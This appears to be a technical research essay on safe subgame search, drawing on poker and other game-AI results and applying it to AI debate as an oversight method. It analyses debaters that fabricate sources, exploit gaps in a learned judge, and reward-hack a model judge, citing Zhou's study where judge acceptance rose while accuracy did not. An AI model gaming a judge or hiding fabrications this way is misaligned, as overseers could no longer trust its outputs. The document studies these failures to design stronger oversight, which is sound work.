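In an invented debate, a proposer secretly fabricates one of its 20 sources, and the challenger has time to check 19. The proposer scores 0.95 if the fake goes unchecked and −0.05 otherwise. Under the blueprint, an equilibrium strategy, the challenger leaves one source unchecked, chosen uniformly at random, so the proposer's expected score is 0 whichever source it fakes.

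Suppose a critic returns −0.05 at every entrance instead of 0. If the challenger leaves source *i* unchecked with probability *p*ᵢ, a proposer that faked source *i* gains *p*ᵢ by entering the subgame. These gains add up to 1 whatever the challenger does, so the gadget accepts every strategy, including one that always skips source 7. A proposer that fakes source 7 then scores 0.95, so a critic error of 0.05 has let exploitability rise from 0 to 0.95.

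The bound by Burch and colleagues gives exactly this figure, 19 · 0.05 = 0.95, and the weighted bound gives 1. If chance had picked the fake source, each weight would be 1/20, and the same critic could have raised exploitability by at most 0.05. A critic therefore needs to be much more accurate when opponents can choose what to hide.

### Why estimates often beat the safe values in poker

The last row of the table gives the best result, although its errors are the largest apart from those in the row with payoffs of −1. Its payoffs of 1/2 and −1/2 are the proposer's values for expanding the argument against a challenger in equilibrium. They are poor estimates of the CBVs against the blueprint, but the search can use them to find where a good challenger would concentrate its defence. The correct CBVs let the proposer keep everything it could earn from the blueprint's mistakes.

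Brown and Sandholm turn this idea into a theorem, which they state for games without private actions. The ideal strategy here is the least exploitable one that the challenger could reach by changing its play only in the subgames. If the estimates are within Δ of the opponent's CBVs against that strategy, then maxmargin, with the estimates as opt-out payoffs, produces a strategy whose exploitability is at most 2Δ above the ideal strategy's.

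The ideal strategy may let the opponent earn up to Δ more than the estimated values, so maxmargin might select a strategy that allows the same excess. The estimates themselves may also be up to Δ too high. At each entrance, the opponent can therefore earn up to 2Δ more than it would against the ideal strategy.

In the flaw debate, estimates within 0.1 of 1/2 and −1/2 would lead maxmargin to a strategy with an exploitability of at most 0.05, well below the theorem's limit of 0.2. With the exact CBVs against the blueprint, maxmargin only reduced exploitability to 0.375. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that the result is at least as good as the blueprint. If the blueprint had an exploitability of 0.05, search could raise it to as much as 0.2 without violating the theorem.

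Maxmargin is also unaffected by any error that is the same at every entrance, because it compares the entrances with one another. It would have kept the random check in the example with 20 sources. With payoffs of −1 and −1 in the flaw debate, it would have named each step half the time. However, when Brown and Sandholm tested both methods on poker with estimated values, resolving worked far better than maxmargin. They suggest that maxmargin is more prone to overfit to the assumptions behind the estimates.

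The estimates help only if they are more accurate than the strategy they replace, and in poker they can be. In one simplified game, Brown and Sandholm calculated that the second player wins 37 thousandths of a big blind per hand in equilibrium. They then solved a version only 0.02% as large. Its strategies were poor, since a best response could win 112 thousandths per hand against the first player's strategy and 21 against the second player's. Yet the estimate of the second player's equilibrium winnings from this smaller game was 35 thousandths, close to the correct 37.

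In their main tests, they estimated the opponent's values with a best response restricted to the blueprint's coarse grouping of the cards. Resolving with these estimates produced a less exploitable strategy than either resolving or maxmargin with exact CBVs in eight of nine tests. In Turn Hold'em with 200 groups, for example, resolving reduced the blueprint's exploitability from 684.6 to 454.9 with exact values and to 120.6 with estimates. The exception was again Large Flop Hold'em with 30,000 groups.

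Brown and Sandholm improved the estimates further by accounting for uncertainty in them. Suppose the opponent's estimated values at two entrances are 1 and 10. One strategy holds the opponent to 0.99 and 9.99, and another to 1.01 and 0. Ordinary resolving selects the first, because the second exceeds the estimate of 1 by 0.01. Brown and Sandholm instead draw each opt-out payoff at random from a distribution around the estimate and show the draw only to the opponent. Exceeding an estimate slightly then carries only a small penalty, so the search can select the second strategy. This reduced exploitability from 30.09 to 10.54 in the exceptional case, and it helped in every test but one.

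DeepStack also used the values that arise when both sides follow the computed strategies, instead of best-response values. In preliminary tests on smaller games, Moravčík and colleagues found that this generally made the program less exploitable and improved its match results. They have no proof that using these values is sound. They suggest this may work because each inexact search gives away a little value, which inflates the opponent's next opt-out payoff, and slightly low estimates offset this. They acknowledge that such estimates could set targets that no strategy can meet, but find that this optimism is generally justified in games like poker.

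### Whether a debate critic could earn the same trust

Learned values can support strong play, as they did in DeepStack, but DeepStack's neural networks were trained on solved positions. Moravčík and colleagues generated 10 million random situations for the fourth shared card, including unusual distributions of hidden hands, and solved each one approximately, using over 175 core-years of computation. They could also test the networks on situations held back from training, where the average Huber loss, a standard measure of error, was 0.026 of the pot for one main network and 0.034 for the other.

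They then attacked the finished program with local best response. One version of the attack targeted the betting round where DeepStack relied most on its networks, and it lost 602 thousandths of a big blind per hand. This failure doesn't prove that other attacks would also fail, but the competition programs had lost heavily to the same method.

Nobody can solve millions of realistic debates to train a critic, so the critic would have to learn from the scores that existing models get when they debate each other. Those scores are neither the CBVs that the no-worse guarantee needs nor the ideal values in the 2Δ theorem. They might still be close to equilibrium values if training has reached something like an equilibrium among the arguments the models know. The poker results give some reason to expect self-play values to help, but the small poker game had the same payoffs as the full one and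 similar strategic choices, while a critic trained on self-play debates may be missing whole types of argument. Kubicek and colleagues found that, even in one-shot games such as rock-paper-scissors, noise in a critic's opt-out payoffs slightly raised the exploitability of blueprints that were already close to equilibrium.

A debate critic would also need more input than the transcript. DeepStack's networks take both players' distributions of possible hands as input and return a separate value for every hand. A critic that takes only the transcript returns the same number for every entrance. In the flaw debate, it would learn the average over the arguments that the blueprint proposer expands, 3/5 · 0 + 2/5 · 1/2 = 0.2, and use it for both steps. This happens to help the challenger there, because the challenger then has to defend better against a flaw in step 2. In another game, the same mistake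 could remove a defence that the challenger needs.

The critic's average error in self-play is a poor guide to its reliability in a gadget. Suppose proposers fabricate a source in one training debate in 1,000, and the critic is wrong by 0.5 in those debates. This adds only 0.0005 to its average error. But a proposer could fabricate a source in every debate, so the entrance for fabricated sources may have a weight close to 1 and add nearly 0.5 to the bound.

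### Auditing the estimates

An audit should therefore create the hidden situations itself. A developer could plant a failed test or a fabricated source, choose the cases in proportion to *w*(*I*), and compare the critic's estimate for each with the scores of actual debates. Scores between −1 and 1 have a standard deviation of at most 1, so 400 debates give a standard error of at most 0.05 for one entrance, and reducing that to 0.01 would take up to 10,000. The toy debates proposed earlier for testing adversaries would also show how far rollouts and critics fall below the exact CBVs.

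In free text, the developer can at least avoid estimates that are too high, because any real opponent's average score is a lower bound on the CBV. The gadget cannot reveal such overestimates. To set the opt-out payoffs cautiously, the developer could train an adversary for each entrance, measure its score on fresh debates, and subtract a margin for sampling error, though nobody appears to have tried this in debate. If an adversary averages 0.30 over 1,000 debates, subtracting three standard errors gives about 0.20. With 20 entrances, the chance that any payoff exceeds the true CBV is then below about 3%.

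The challenger adopts a new strategy only if it holds the proposer to these payoffs at every entrance, and otherwise keeps its blueprint. A strategy that passes satisfies *V*′ ≤ *v̂* ≤ *V*, so the theorem of Burch and colleagues applies without exact CBVs. The procedure is safe even with a weak adversary, but a weak adversary sets lower limits on the proposer's payoffs, so the search may find no strategy that passes. In the example of the failed test, the challenger would have to hold the proposer to 0.01 if it used rollouts, which may be impossible, but only to 0.34 if it used the trained adversary.

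The procedure still requires the challenger to know *V*′, the most that any proposer could earn against the new strategy. The gadget's solution gives *V*′ only if the search covered every reply the proposer might write.

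## Searching over messages and solving with a neural policy

A program can list every move in a small poker game, but a debater that searches can list only some of the messages it might send and some of the replies it might get. Its opponent may write anything, including replies the debater didn't list.

If the search leaves out some of the debater's good messages, it may find little to improve, but it stays safe as long as the debater can still continue as its blueprint would. Leaving out the opponent's replies is more serious, because the safety proof depends on limiting what the opponent can earn with any reply.

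### Replies that are not on the list

Suppose everything in a debate is public, the challenger must raise one of two objections, and the proposer then gives the final reply. The proposer's payoffs are as follows.

| Challenger's objection | Proposer denies it | Proposer restates the claim | Proposer cites an exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Broad | −0.3 | −0.1 | 0.8 |

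The blueprint raises the narrow objection. The search lists only the first two replies, so it computes a proposer payoff of 0.2 after the narrow objection and −0.1 after the broad one. It therefore switches to the broad one. This lowers the proposer's payoff by 0.3 if the proposer uses only listed replies. But a proposer that cites the exception now gets 0.8 instead of 0.3. Exploitability has risen by 0.5, although every payoff was exact and the solver made no mistake.

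The same reasoning gives a general bound. Let *V*′(*I*) be the most a proposer can earn at entrance *I* against the new strategy, let *V*′_L(*I*) be the most it can earn with listed replies only, and call the difference δ(*I*). With exact opt-out payoffs, an exact solution of the gadget keeps *V*′_L(*I*) at or below the blueprint's value *V*(*I*), because the challenger could always play its blueprint. So *V*′(*I*) ≤ *V*(*I*) + δ(*I*), and

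rise in exploitability ≤ Σ *w*(*I*) · δ(*I*),

where *w*(*I*) is again the probability of reaching *I* if the proposer tries to. Against listed replies the guarantee holds in full. Against all others it is only as good as δ, which is 0.9 in the example.

Testing the list against the blueprint gives a poor estimate of δ. The exception was worth only 0.1 more than the best listed reply against the narrow objection, but 0.9 more against the broad one. A search looks for strategies that do well against the list, so it tends to find strategies whose weaknesses the listed replies don't exploit. A better test would train an adversary against the new strategy, add the adversary's replies to the list, and search again. This can close the gaps the adversary finds, but it cannot show that none remain.

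### Nested solving in poker

Poker programs have a milder form of the problem. Players can bet almost any amount, but a program prepares for only a few sizes. The older remedy, action translation, treats any other bet as a similar one the program has prepared for, so a $101 bet might be treated as a $100 bet. The program then gives a reply it prepared for a different situation.

Brown and Sandholm instead work out a reply to the actual bet, a method they call nested subgame solving.

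1. After an unlisted bet, the program builds a new subgame that starts just after the bet and covers every hand either player might hold.
2. It solves this subgame with a gadget.
3. It adds the solution to its blueprint, which now covers the new bet.
4. If the opponent makes another unlisted bet, the program repeats the process.

The blueprint has no reply to the unlisted bet, so the opponent has no CBV after it to use as the opt-out payoff. The program could generate a reply by action translation and calculate a best response to it, but this would be slow, and action translation is very exploitable. Brown and Sandholm instead use the opponent's value just before the bet, as Moravčík and colleagues do, and calculate it from the listed sizes alone. This gives up the strict no-worse guarantee, and the result depends on how accurate the estimate is.

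Another version takes more compute because it starts the subgame before the bet and recomputes the replies to every bet size. Unsafe solving requires this version, because the blueprint gives no probability that a player with a particular hand would make an unlisted bet. If the opponent's first bet is unlisted, the program has to solve the whole game again.

Brown and Sandholm tested these methods in a form of Flop Hold'em where one player could bet 0.5, 0.75 or 1 times the pot, but the other player's program accounted for only the smallest and largest sizes. With action translation, that program was exploitable for 1,465 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Nested solving lowered this to between 119 and 150, depending on the gadget. Reach-maxmargin did best at 119.1, and unsafe solving reached 148.3.

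A neural debater does not need action translation because it can read and answer any message. For such a debater, nested solving means searching again after an unexpected message. The new search can improve the debater's later replies but cannot take back a message it has already sent. In the example with two objections, the exception comes only after the challenger has raised the broad objection, and by then the debate is over.

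The poker test was also fairly easy, since a bet of 0.75 lies between two listed sizes. Brown and Sandholm find that a few near-optimal bets are generally enough for accurate opt-out estimates. No similar evidence exists for arguments, and a new argument may have little in common with any on the list.

### Best-of-N debating

The most common form of search in debate experiments ignores the opponent's replies. In best-of-N debating, a debater writes N possible messages, a model scores each for persuasiveness, and the debater sends the highest-scoring one. Khan and colleagues used this method in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) and found that judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive. Later work has partly moved this optimisation into training. Arcadia's experiment scored 50 solutions against 50 critiques each. This came closer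 to a real game because a program could solve such a table of scores for a mixed strategy, though the strategy would cover only the sampled messages.

Best-of-N has no safety guarantee, and it is especially bad at preserving a mixed strategy. In the flaw debate, the challenger's optimal strategy is to name step 1 a quarter of the time and step 2 otherwise. If the proposer also plays its equilibrium strategy, both accusations do equally well, so a tiny bias in the scoring model determines which one is chosen. If the model scores naming step 1 slightly higher, the challenger names step 1 whenever at least one of its N samples does.

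| Number of samples | Probability of naming step 1 | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 0.43 |
| 8 | 0.90 | 0.65 |

The earlier bound for opponents that stay close to the training opponents also gives a weak limit on the damage here. Best-of-N makes any message at most N times as likely as before, so over *m* messages the debater loses at most N^*m* times as often to any given opponent. With two samples and one message, a worst-case loss rate of 10% can rise to at most 20%. With four samples and three messages, the factor is 64, and the bound is useless unless the blueprint loses less than one debate in 64.

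### Game of Thought

*Game of Thought* (Cui, Ling and Ng, 2026) uses more of the techniques developed for poker. It uses subgame search to choose questions written by a language model in an adversarial version of Twenty Questions. One player secretly picks an item from a known list. The other asks yes/no questions until only one item fits the answers, and loses one point per question.

A small example from the paper shows why the questioner should randomise. The items are Oppenheimer, Alan Turing and the film *A Beautiful Mind*, and the questioner can ask whether the item has to do with codes, is a film or is a person. The answer to each question is "no" for exactly one item. If the questioner always starts with the same question, the opponent can pick an item that takes two questions to identify. If the questioner picks the first question at random, every item takes ⅓ · 1 + ⅔ · 2 ≈ 1.67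 questions on average.

On a longer list, the method works as follows at each turn.

1. A language model proposes three questions about the items that remain.
2. The model answers each question for every remaining item, which splits the items into two groups. It repeats both steps for each group until the tree is three questions deep.
3. Where the tree stops, the program estimates the number of questions still needed as log₂ of the number of items left. This is optimistic, because it assumes that every later question will split the items in half.
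4. The program turns the tree into a game in which the opponent may pick its item again from those that remain, and solves this game approximately.
5. It draws the next question from the solution's probabilities.

The gadget lets the opponent choose again. Cui and colleagues argue in an appendix that this amounts to maxmargin with one entrance for each remaining item. Maxmargin normally subtracts each entrance's opt-out payoff, but their estimate of that payoff depends only on how many items are left, so it is the same at every entrance and subtracting it would change nothing.

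Their theorem states that the method is safe with respect to such estimates, a weaker guarantee than safety with respect to a blueprint. Suppose the blueprint would need one more question for item A and three more for item B. A search that treats the two items alike might return a strategy that needs two more for each. If A already needed the most questions over the whole game, the extra question makes the worst case worse.

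The experiments still show a clear benefit from planning for the worst case. The table below gives the number of questions needed for the hardest item, with GPT-4.1 as the language model. Of the two alternatives, the first also searches three questions ahead but assumes that every item is equally likely, and the second asks the model for its next question.

| Items | Game of Thought | Search assuming equal likelihood | Direct prompting |
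|---|---|---|---|
| 136 common items | 10.2 | 11 | 13.8 |
| 128 items, mostly animals | 11.8 | 13 | 16.2 |
| 100 diseases | 12.2 | 13 | 16.8 |
| 59 car faults | 7.9 | 9 | 12.7 |
| 25 cat and dog breeds | 7.4 | 9 | 7.8 |

For the diseases, the paper also measured the average number of questions, which was about the same for both search methods. When some items, such as dangerous diseases, mattered more than others, Game of Thought's worst-case cost was 15% to 40% lower than the other search's.

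Cui and colleagues also built the complete game for the 25 breeds. It had 3,763 information sets and took five to six hours to construct, because each call to the language model takes seconds. Solving it gave a worst case of 5.64 questions, compared with 7.4 for the three-question search. The comparison is not exact, because the complete game excluded questions that make no progress, but it suggests that stopping early and relying on an optimistic estimate substantially increases the number of questions needed in the worst case.

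The list of candidate questions also matters. In one test on the breeds, one item had a weight of 100 and all the others a weight of 1, so the best opening was to ask about the heavy item directly. The method found this strategy when the list included that question, and did much worse when it didn't. Leaving the question out is the milder kind of omission, where the searching player's own good messages are missing.

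The more dangerous kind cannot occur in this game, because the opponent moves once and every later answer is yes or no. Cui and colleagues also assume that the model answering the questions never makes a mistake. When they tried to reproduce earlier work without this assumption, wrong answers often eliminated the true item and forced a restart, which drastically increased the worst-case number of questions. Their own experiments reuse the answers from the search tree as the opponent's answers, so the two can never disagree. A debate lacks both protections because the opponent writes free text and the judge can be wrong.

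### Running the gadget with a neural network

Game of Thought still builds a tree. Kubicek and colleagues avoid building one by continuing to train the player's neural network during the game, starting from the current position. They never write out the gadget, but change the training so that the network learns as if the gadget were there. In terms of a debate where the challenger searches, each round of training works as follows.

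1. A belief model draws a position that fits what the players know, such as "the test failed" or "the test passed".
2. A copy of the debaters' network plays the debate to the end from that position, for both sides.
3. A small temporary network, the gadget actor, gives the probability that the proposer enters the subgame from that position instead of opting out.
4. The value of entering comes from the debate just played. The opt-out payoff comes from the blueprint's critic, which estimates what the proposer would get if both sides followed the blueprint. The gadget actor shifts towards the better option.
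5. The copied network also learns from the debate by a policy-gradient update, which makes moves that led to good results more likely. The size of the update is proportional to the probability of entering, so positions where the proposer would opt out have little influence.

The rounds continue until time runs out, and the challenger then replies using the updated network. Kubicek and colleagues chose resolving over maxmargin because maxmargin has the opponent choose among all the entrances at once, and in a large game nobody knows in advance how many there are. Resolving needs only a choice between two options at each sampled position.

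The belief model is a transformer that generates a sequence of moves leading to a possible position. It must match the gadget's probabilities, which leave out the opponent's own choices, rather than how often positions occur in ordinary play. Kubicek and colleagues therefore weight each training example by one divided by the probability that the opponent would have played that way. In the flaw debate, the blueprint proposer expands three quarters of the time when the flaw is in step 1 and half the time when it is in step 2, so ordinary play produces the two positions in a ratio of 3 to 2. Weights of 4/3 and 2 restore the correct ratio of 1 to 1.

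This correction could be difficult in debate. If the blueprint proposer never fabricates a test result, no training example contains a fabricated one, and reweighting the examples can't add one. The weights could also vary enormously when messages are long. If each word of a 100-word message is on average 5% more likely when the test passed than when it failed, the whole message is 1.05¹⁰⁰ ≈ 131 times as likely when the test passed. One sampled position would then count as much as 131 others, which would make training very noisy.

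The neural method needs no list of candidate messages, because the network can write any message. But it learns only from replies that come up in training, so a reply that never comes up has the same effect as one missing from a list. The safety theorem applies once training has reached an equilibrium of the gadget over all possible replies.

The number of debates needed for training is another obstacle. For their large games, Kubicek and colleagues used networks with two hidden layers and trained for 10 or 30 seconds per decision, in batches of 256. At that batch size, a single update in debate would require 256 complete debates, each with a verdict from the judge.

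### What the experiments found

In the small games, search helped weak blueprints, but resolving seemed to make the strongest ones for Goofspiel and Leduc hold'em slightly worse. Kubicek and colleagues suggest that errors may have built up because each search started from the strategy left by earlier searches that had not fully converged. The critic, the belief model and the sampled games also added noise.

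Stopping early carries a particular risk with this method. In one-shot games such as rock-paper-scissors, exploitability first rose and later settled close to the blueprint's level. The gadget actor starts with random weights, so at first it does not represent an opponent that enters when that is to its advantage. A debater that ran out of time during this phase could be easier to beat than if it had not searched.

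The win rate of over 80% in Battleship came from matches where both sides had the same extra computing time. The searching player used it to train from the current position, while its opponent continued ordinary training from the start of the game. The two players came from separate training runs, so the searching player could not rely on knowing its opponent's strategy. The result shows that training on the current position is a good use of computing time, but it does not show that the search was safe.

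More time helped the methods that sampled from every position consistent with public information, but it seemed to hurt the knowledge-limited version, which samples only from the player's own information set. In the matches, resolving may have done worse than unsafe solving because it scales down its updates by the probability of entering the subgame, which slows learning.

In early experiments, training a neural network on one subgame also changed its play in others and made it a worse player overall. A program that stores its strategy as a table avoids this problem, but a network uses the same weights for every position. Kubicek and colleagues therefore restore the original weights after every game. A debater would need the same precaution, since the safety theorem assumes that nothing changes outside the subgame.

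### Staying close to a fixed reference policy

Kubicek and colleagues also prove a different kind of guarantee, which needs no gadget. It applies when each player's reward includes a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference policy, here the blueprint. The penalty is η times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. A larger η keeps the solution closer to the blueprint.

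If ‖*R*‖ is the largest payoff in absolute terms and ε is the blueprint's exploitability, added up over both sides, then the exploitability of the solution is at most

ε + ‖*R*‖ · √(4ε/η).

The proof has three steps.

1. In an equilibrium of the game with penalties, neither player gains by going back to the blueprint. Adding the two players' conditions together shows that their total divergence from the blueprint, multiplied by η, is at most what the players could have gained against the blueprint. That gain is at most ε, so the divergence is at most ε/η.
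2. By a standard result called Pinsker's inequality, a small KL divergence means that the probabilities themselves have changed little.
3. A small change in one player's probabilities can change the payoffs only slightly, by at most ‖*R*‖ times the size of the change.

The first step limits the divergence both from the solution to the blueprint and from the blueprint to the solution. Using both limits would replace the 4 in the formula with a 2.

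Suppose ε = 0.02 and ‖*R*‖ = 1. With η = 1, the bound is 0.02 + √0.08 ≈ 0.30. With η = 0.1, it is 0.02 + √0.8 ≈ 0.91. To keep the possible rise above ε to 0.05, η would have to be 32, which leaves the search almost no room to change anything. The bound therefore limits how much worse the result can be, but doesn't guarantee that it is no worse. It is tightest for blueprints that are already excellent, because it shrinks to zero along with ε.

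The bound holds for a player that solves the whole game with the penalty, but it can fail for a player that searches only the current subgame with a fixed belief about the opponent. In the flaw debate, suppose the challenger's blueprint is the optimal ¼ and ¾. The proposer's blueprint rests, except that when the flaw is in step 1, it expands 1% of the time. The challenger could gain only 0.0075 per debate against this proposer, so ε = 0.0075. With η = 1, the bound for solving the whole game is 0.18.

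Suppose the challenger sees an expansion and searches from there. It concludes that the flaw must be in step 1. Even with the penalty, its best reply is to name step 1 with probability 0.71, which raises its exploitability from 0 to 0.46. Solving the whole game would weight the gain from catching this proposer by the 1-in-200 chance that it expands, but would count the penalty in full. A search that starts after the expansion counts both in full.

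Kubicek and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They argue that in practice a strong blueprint usually has low exploitability within each subgame too, so the penalty outweighs what the search could gain by moving away from the blueprint. In their one-shot games, a fixed reference kept the player close to equilibrium. When the reference followed the strategy during the search, the player drifted towards a best response to its expected opponent and became exploitable.

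A developer also has to know ε to use the bound, but trained adversaries give only a lower limit on it. If the true ε is 0.4 instead of 0.02, the bound with η = 1 rises from 0.30 to 1.66. The penalty may still be a useful precaution, because it limits how far the strategy can move even in a knowledge-limited search.

### A single update per turn

Another way to limit the damage is to take only one step away from the blueprint. Sokota, Farina and colleagues (2023) proposed this in *The Update-Equivalence Framework for Decision-Time Planning* for games with too much hidden information for ordinary subgame solving. In a game with no public information, for instance, a complete subgame is the whole game.

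Their method plans only for the player's current situation. It samples positions that fit what the player knows, plays out each possible move many times with the existing policies, and averages the payoffs. It then updates the policy once, as one step of a training algorithm would. In the simplest version, it multiplies each move's probability by *e*^(*sq*) and rescales, where *q* is the move's average payoff and *s* is the step size. For two-player zero-sum games, they add a pull towards a reference policy, because the simple version can cycle even in rock-paper-scissors. If the reference is the blueprint, the pull only makes the step smaller.

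Sokota, Farina and colleagues prove that a small enough step never makes play worse in fully cooperative games, where all players share the same payoff. For zero-sum games such as debate, they offer only experimental evidence. In small versions of Dark Hex and Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, they started with a player that moved at random and trained an adversary against it before and after adding search. On a scale from 0 to 100, the adversary's score fell from 74 to 50 in the first game and from 78 to 50 in the second. These scores are lower bounds on exploitability, and random play is easy to improve on.

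The method has since worked on a much larger scale. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search*, used it in Ataraxos, their program for Stratego, a board game in which each player hides the identity of their pieces. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025), a retitled version of the paper, explains that a belief network samples possible arrangements of the hidden pieces before every move. The program plays each candidate move forward for a limited number of turns and then makes one update. This update can be larger than those in training, partly because it changes only the probabilities for the current position. It therefore avoids the leak between subgames that Kubicek and colleagues found when they updated the network itself.

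A small step limits the gains as well as the damage. In the large games that Kubicek and colleagues tested, every method that kept training beat the single update. In Battleship, the single update improved only slightly on the blueprint.

In debate, a single update would be a gentler form of best-of-N. The debater would write N messages and score them, but it would draw one at random with weights *e*^(*sq*) instead of always sending the best. Suppose the optimal challenger in the flaw debate believes the chance of a flaw in step 1 is 3/5. With *s* = 0.1, its probability of naming step 1 rises from 0.25 to 0.258, and its exploitability is 0.008. With *s* = 1, the probability rises to 0.33, and the exploitability is 0.08.

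The earlier limit on best-of-N also becomes much tighter. If scores lie between −1 and 1, the weights differ by at most a factor of *e*^(2*s*), so no message becomes more than *e*^(2*s*) times as likely as before. With *s* = 0.1 and three messages, the debater loses to any given opponent at most *e*^0.6 ≈ 1.82 times as often as its blueprint would, compared with 64 times for best-of-four. This bound holds even if the scores are wrong and the opponent sends a reply nobody listed, though no paper on debate appears to state it. It is still far from a no-worse guarantee, because it allows a worst-case loss rate of 30% to rise as high as 55%.

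### Searching again on the next turn

A debater that searches with a gadget on several turns has to remember what it decided earlier. Suppose a challenger can open with a narrow objection, which holds the proposer to 0.2, or with a broad one, which leads to a second exchange. Under the blueprint, the proposer could get 0.4 from that exchange. The first search finds a way to hold the proposer to 0 there, so the challenger opens with the broad objection.

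On its next turn, the challenger searches again. If it still takes its opt-out payoffs from the original blueprint, the gadget accepts any strategy that holds the proposer to 0.4. The proposer may then end up with 0.4, although the challenger would have held it to 0.2 by following the blueprint and raising the narrow objection. To stay safe, the challenger has to treat the result of the first search as its new blueprint and use an opt-out payoff of 0 in the second.

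The probabilities of the starting positions also have to reflect the earlier search. Suppose the challenger has private evidence in half of all debates and, under its blueprint, raises the broad objection equally often with or without that evidence. After the first search, it raises the objection 90% of the time with the evidence and 10% of the time without. The second search should weight the starting positions with and without the evidence 9 to 1, because a proposer that sees the objection can infer those odds. Using the blueprint's weights of 1 to 1 would prepare the challenger for a proposer that ignores what the objection reveals.

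Kubicek and colleagues' neural method starts each search from the weights left by the previous one and keeps training the belief model alongside the policy. They warn that an outdated belief model could badly bias the search in long games. A debater using this method would have to keep its updated weights until the debate ends and only then restore the originals.

The single-update method needs none of this because, on every turn, it assumes that all other moves follow the original policy. This assumption becomes less accurate as the steps get larger. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, Sokota, Farina and colleagues found that steps that were too large could make play worse than the blueprint, because the positions the players reached no longer matched the ones the search had sampled.

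## A learned judge as the source of payoffs

The calculations so far assume that the payoff of a finished debate is known. Poker programs can assume this because the rules of poker determine who wins the pot. A debater's search usually relies on a learned judge, whose scores may differ from the verdict the developer wants.

### Three different payoffs

Suppose a proposer submits a program with a rare bug, and the challenger never mentions the bug. A learned judge gives the proposer 0.8. A careful engineer with plenty of time to read the same transcript would give 0.2. The program is wrong, so a payoff based on its actual correctness would be −1.

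The search uses 0.8, but the intended payoff is 0.2, since the purpose of debate is to extend human judgement. A better learned judge could close that gap. Only a better debate could close the gap between 0.2 and −1, because the engineer missed a bug that nobody pointed out.

In poker, the payoff a program calculates for a finished hand is the payoff the players receive, so there is no separate correct answer to compare it with. In the formal game of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the verifier can consult human judgement on particular questions, but a separate definition fixes the correct answer. Experiments often leave out the human. Kenton and colleagues, for example, compare their learned judge's verdicts directly with the output of an answer checker.

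### When the judge is close on every transcript

Let *û*(*z*) be the learned judge's average score for the searching debater after transcript *z*, and let *u*(*z*) be the intended payoff. Suppose the two never differ by more than ε. Let *g*(σ) be the guaranteed payoff of a strategy σ, which is its expected intended payoff against the opponent that makes that payoff lowest, and let *ĝ*(σ) be the same quantity with *û* in place of *u*.

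**Transfer result.** If a search turns the blueprint σ into a strategy σ′ that is safe under the learned judge, then *g*(σ′) ≥ *g*(σ) − 2ε.

1. Fix both debaters' strategies. The expected payoffs under the two judges average over the same transcripts with the same probabilities, so they differ by at most ε.
2. This holds for every opponent, so the worst cases also differ by at most ε. Hence *g*(σ′) ≥ *ĝ*(σ′) − ε and *ĝ*(σ) ≥ *g*(σ) − ε.
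3. Safety under the learned judge means *ĝ*(σ′) ≥ *ĝ*(σ). Putting the three inequalities together gives *g*(σ′) ≥ *ĝ*(σ′) − ε ≥ *ĝ*(σ) − ε ≥ *g*(σ) − 2ε.

With ε = 0.05, the search can lower the guaranteed payoff by at most 0.10. If the blueprint guarantees 0.20, or a 60% win rate, the resulting strategy guarantees at least 0.10, or 55%. A loss of the full 0.10 is possible. For example, if a careful human would score two closing arguments 0.20 and 0.10, but the learned judge scores both 0.15, a safe search may replace the first with the second.

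*Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games* (Areyan Viqueria, Cousins and colleagues, 2019) proves a related result for games whose payoffs are known only through a noisy simulator. If two games' payoffs differ by at most ε everywhere, and players use an equilibrium of one game in the other, no player can gain more than 2ε by changing strategy.

Errors in the opt-out payoffs and the solver add to the 2ε. Unlike those errors, judge error does not build up over several searches with the same judge. Each search leaves *ĝ* no lower than before, so the last strategy still guarantees at least *g*(σ) − 2ε.

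The condition on ε is hard to meet. A judge that gives a single yes-or-no verdict has an error of either 0 or 2 on the scale from −1 to 1. A judge that votes several times can have a smaller error, but if the human verdict is clear, ε = 0.05 requires each vote to match it with a probability of at least 97.5% on every transcript. Averaging eight votes, as Kenton and colleagues do, reduces random variation but doesn't correct a mistake that all the votes share.

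### Why a low average error is not enough

Suppose a judge agrees with a careful human on 999 of 1,000 transcripts, but on the remaining one it gives the debater 0.9 where the human would give −0.6. Its average error is only 0.0015.

A debater that writes 1,000 independent candidate messages, each of which ends the debate, has a 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63% chance of producing at least one misjudged transcript. If no sound message scores above 0.5, the debater sends a misjudged one whenever it finds one. Its selected transcripts then have an average error of 0.63 · 1.5 ≈ 0.95, over 600 times the judge's ordinary average error. The chance of finding a misjudged transcript is about 10% with 100 candidates and over 99% with 5,000.

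The calculation assumes that errors occur independently. If the judge instead misjudged every transcript on one question in 1,000 and none on the others, extra candidates would make no difference. A developer therefore needs to know both how common errors are and how they are distributed within each question.

When the judge errs in the opponent's favour, the harm is different, because the search defends against an attack that a careful human would reject and may give up protection against a real one.

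The earlier bound for strategies that stay close to training also limits judge error. If search makes no transcript more than *C* times as likely as in training, the average error grows by at most a factor of *C*. For a single small update on each of three messages, the factor was 1.82, so an average error of 0.0015 would stay below 0.003. But the bound holds only against an opponent whose play has not changed. A worst-case opponent can make rare transcripts common, however close the searching debater stays to its training strategy.

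### Judge error under optimisation

Researchers studied this problem in learned reward models before they studied it in debate. Kenton and colleagues cite 2023 work by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, who established scaling laws for overoptimisation, in which a policy's learned reward keeps rising while its real performance gets worse.

Language models acting as judges have the same weakness. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained small Qwen3 models on grade-school mathematics problems, using a model's own verdicts as the reward. The judge saw no reference answer. For the main four-billion-parameter model, the judge's acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. A control run that rewarded correct answers instead did not inflate the judge's verdicts.

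Zhou kept accuracy low by having the model answer without reasoning. With reasoning, the model solved most of the problems, and the gap between acceptance and accuracy was only about 9 to 13 percentage points. The gap cannot exceed the share of wrong answers, so it can be largest on tasks the model usually fails, which are also the tasks where outside supervision matters most.

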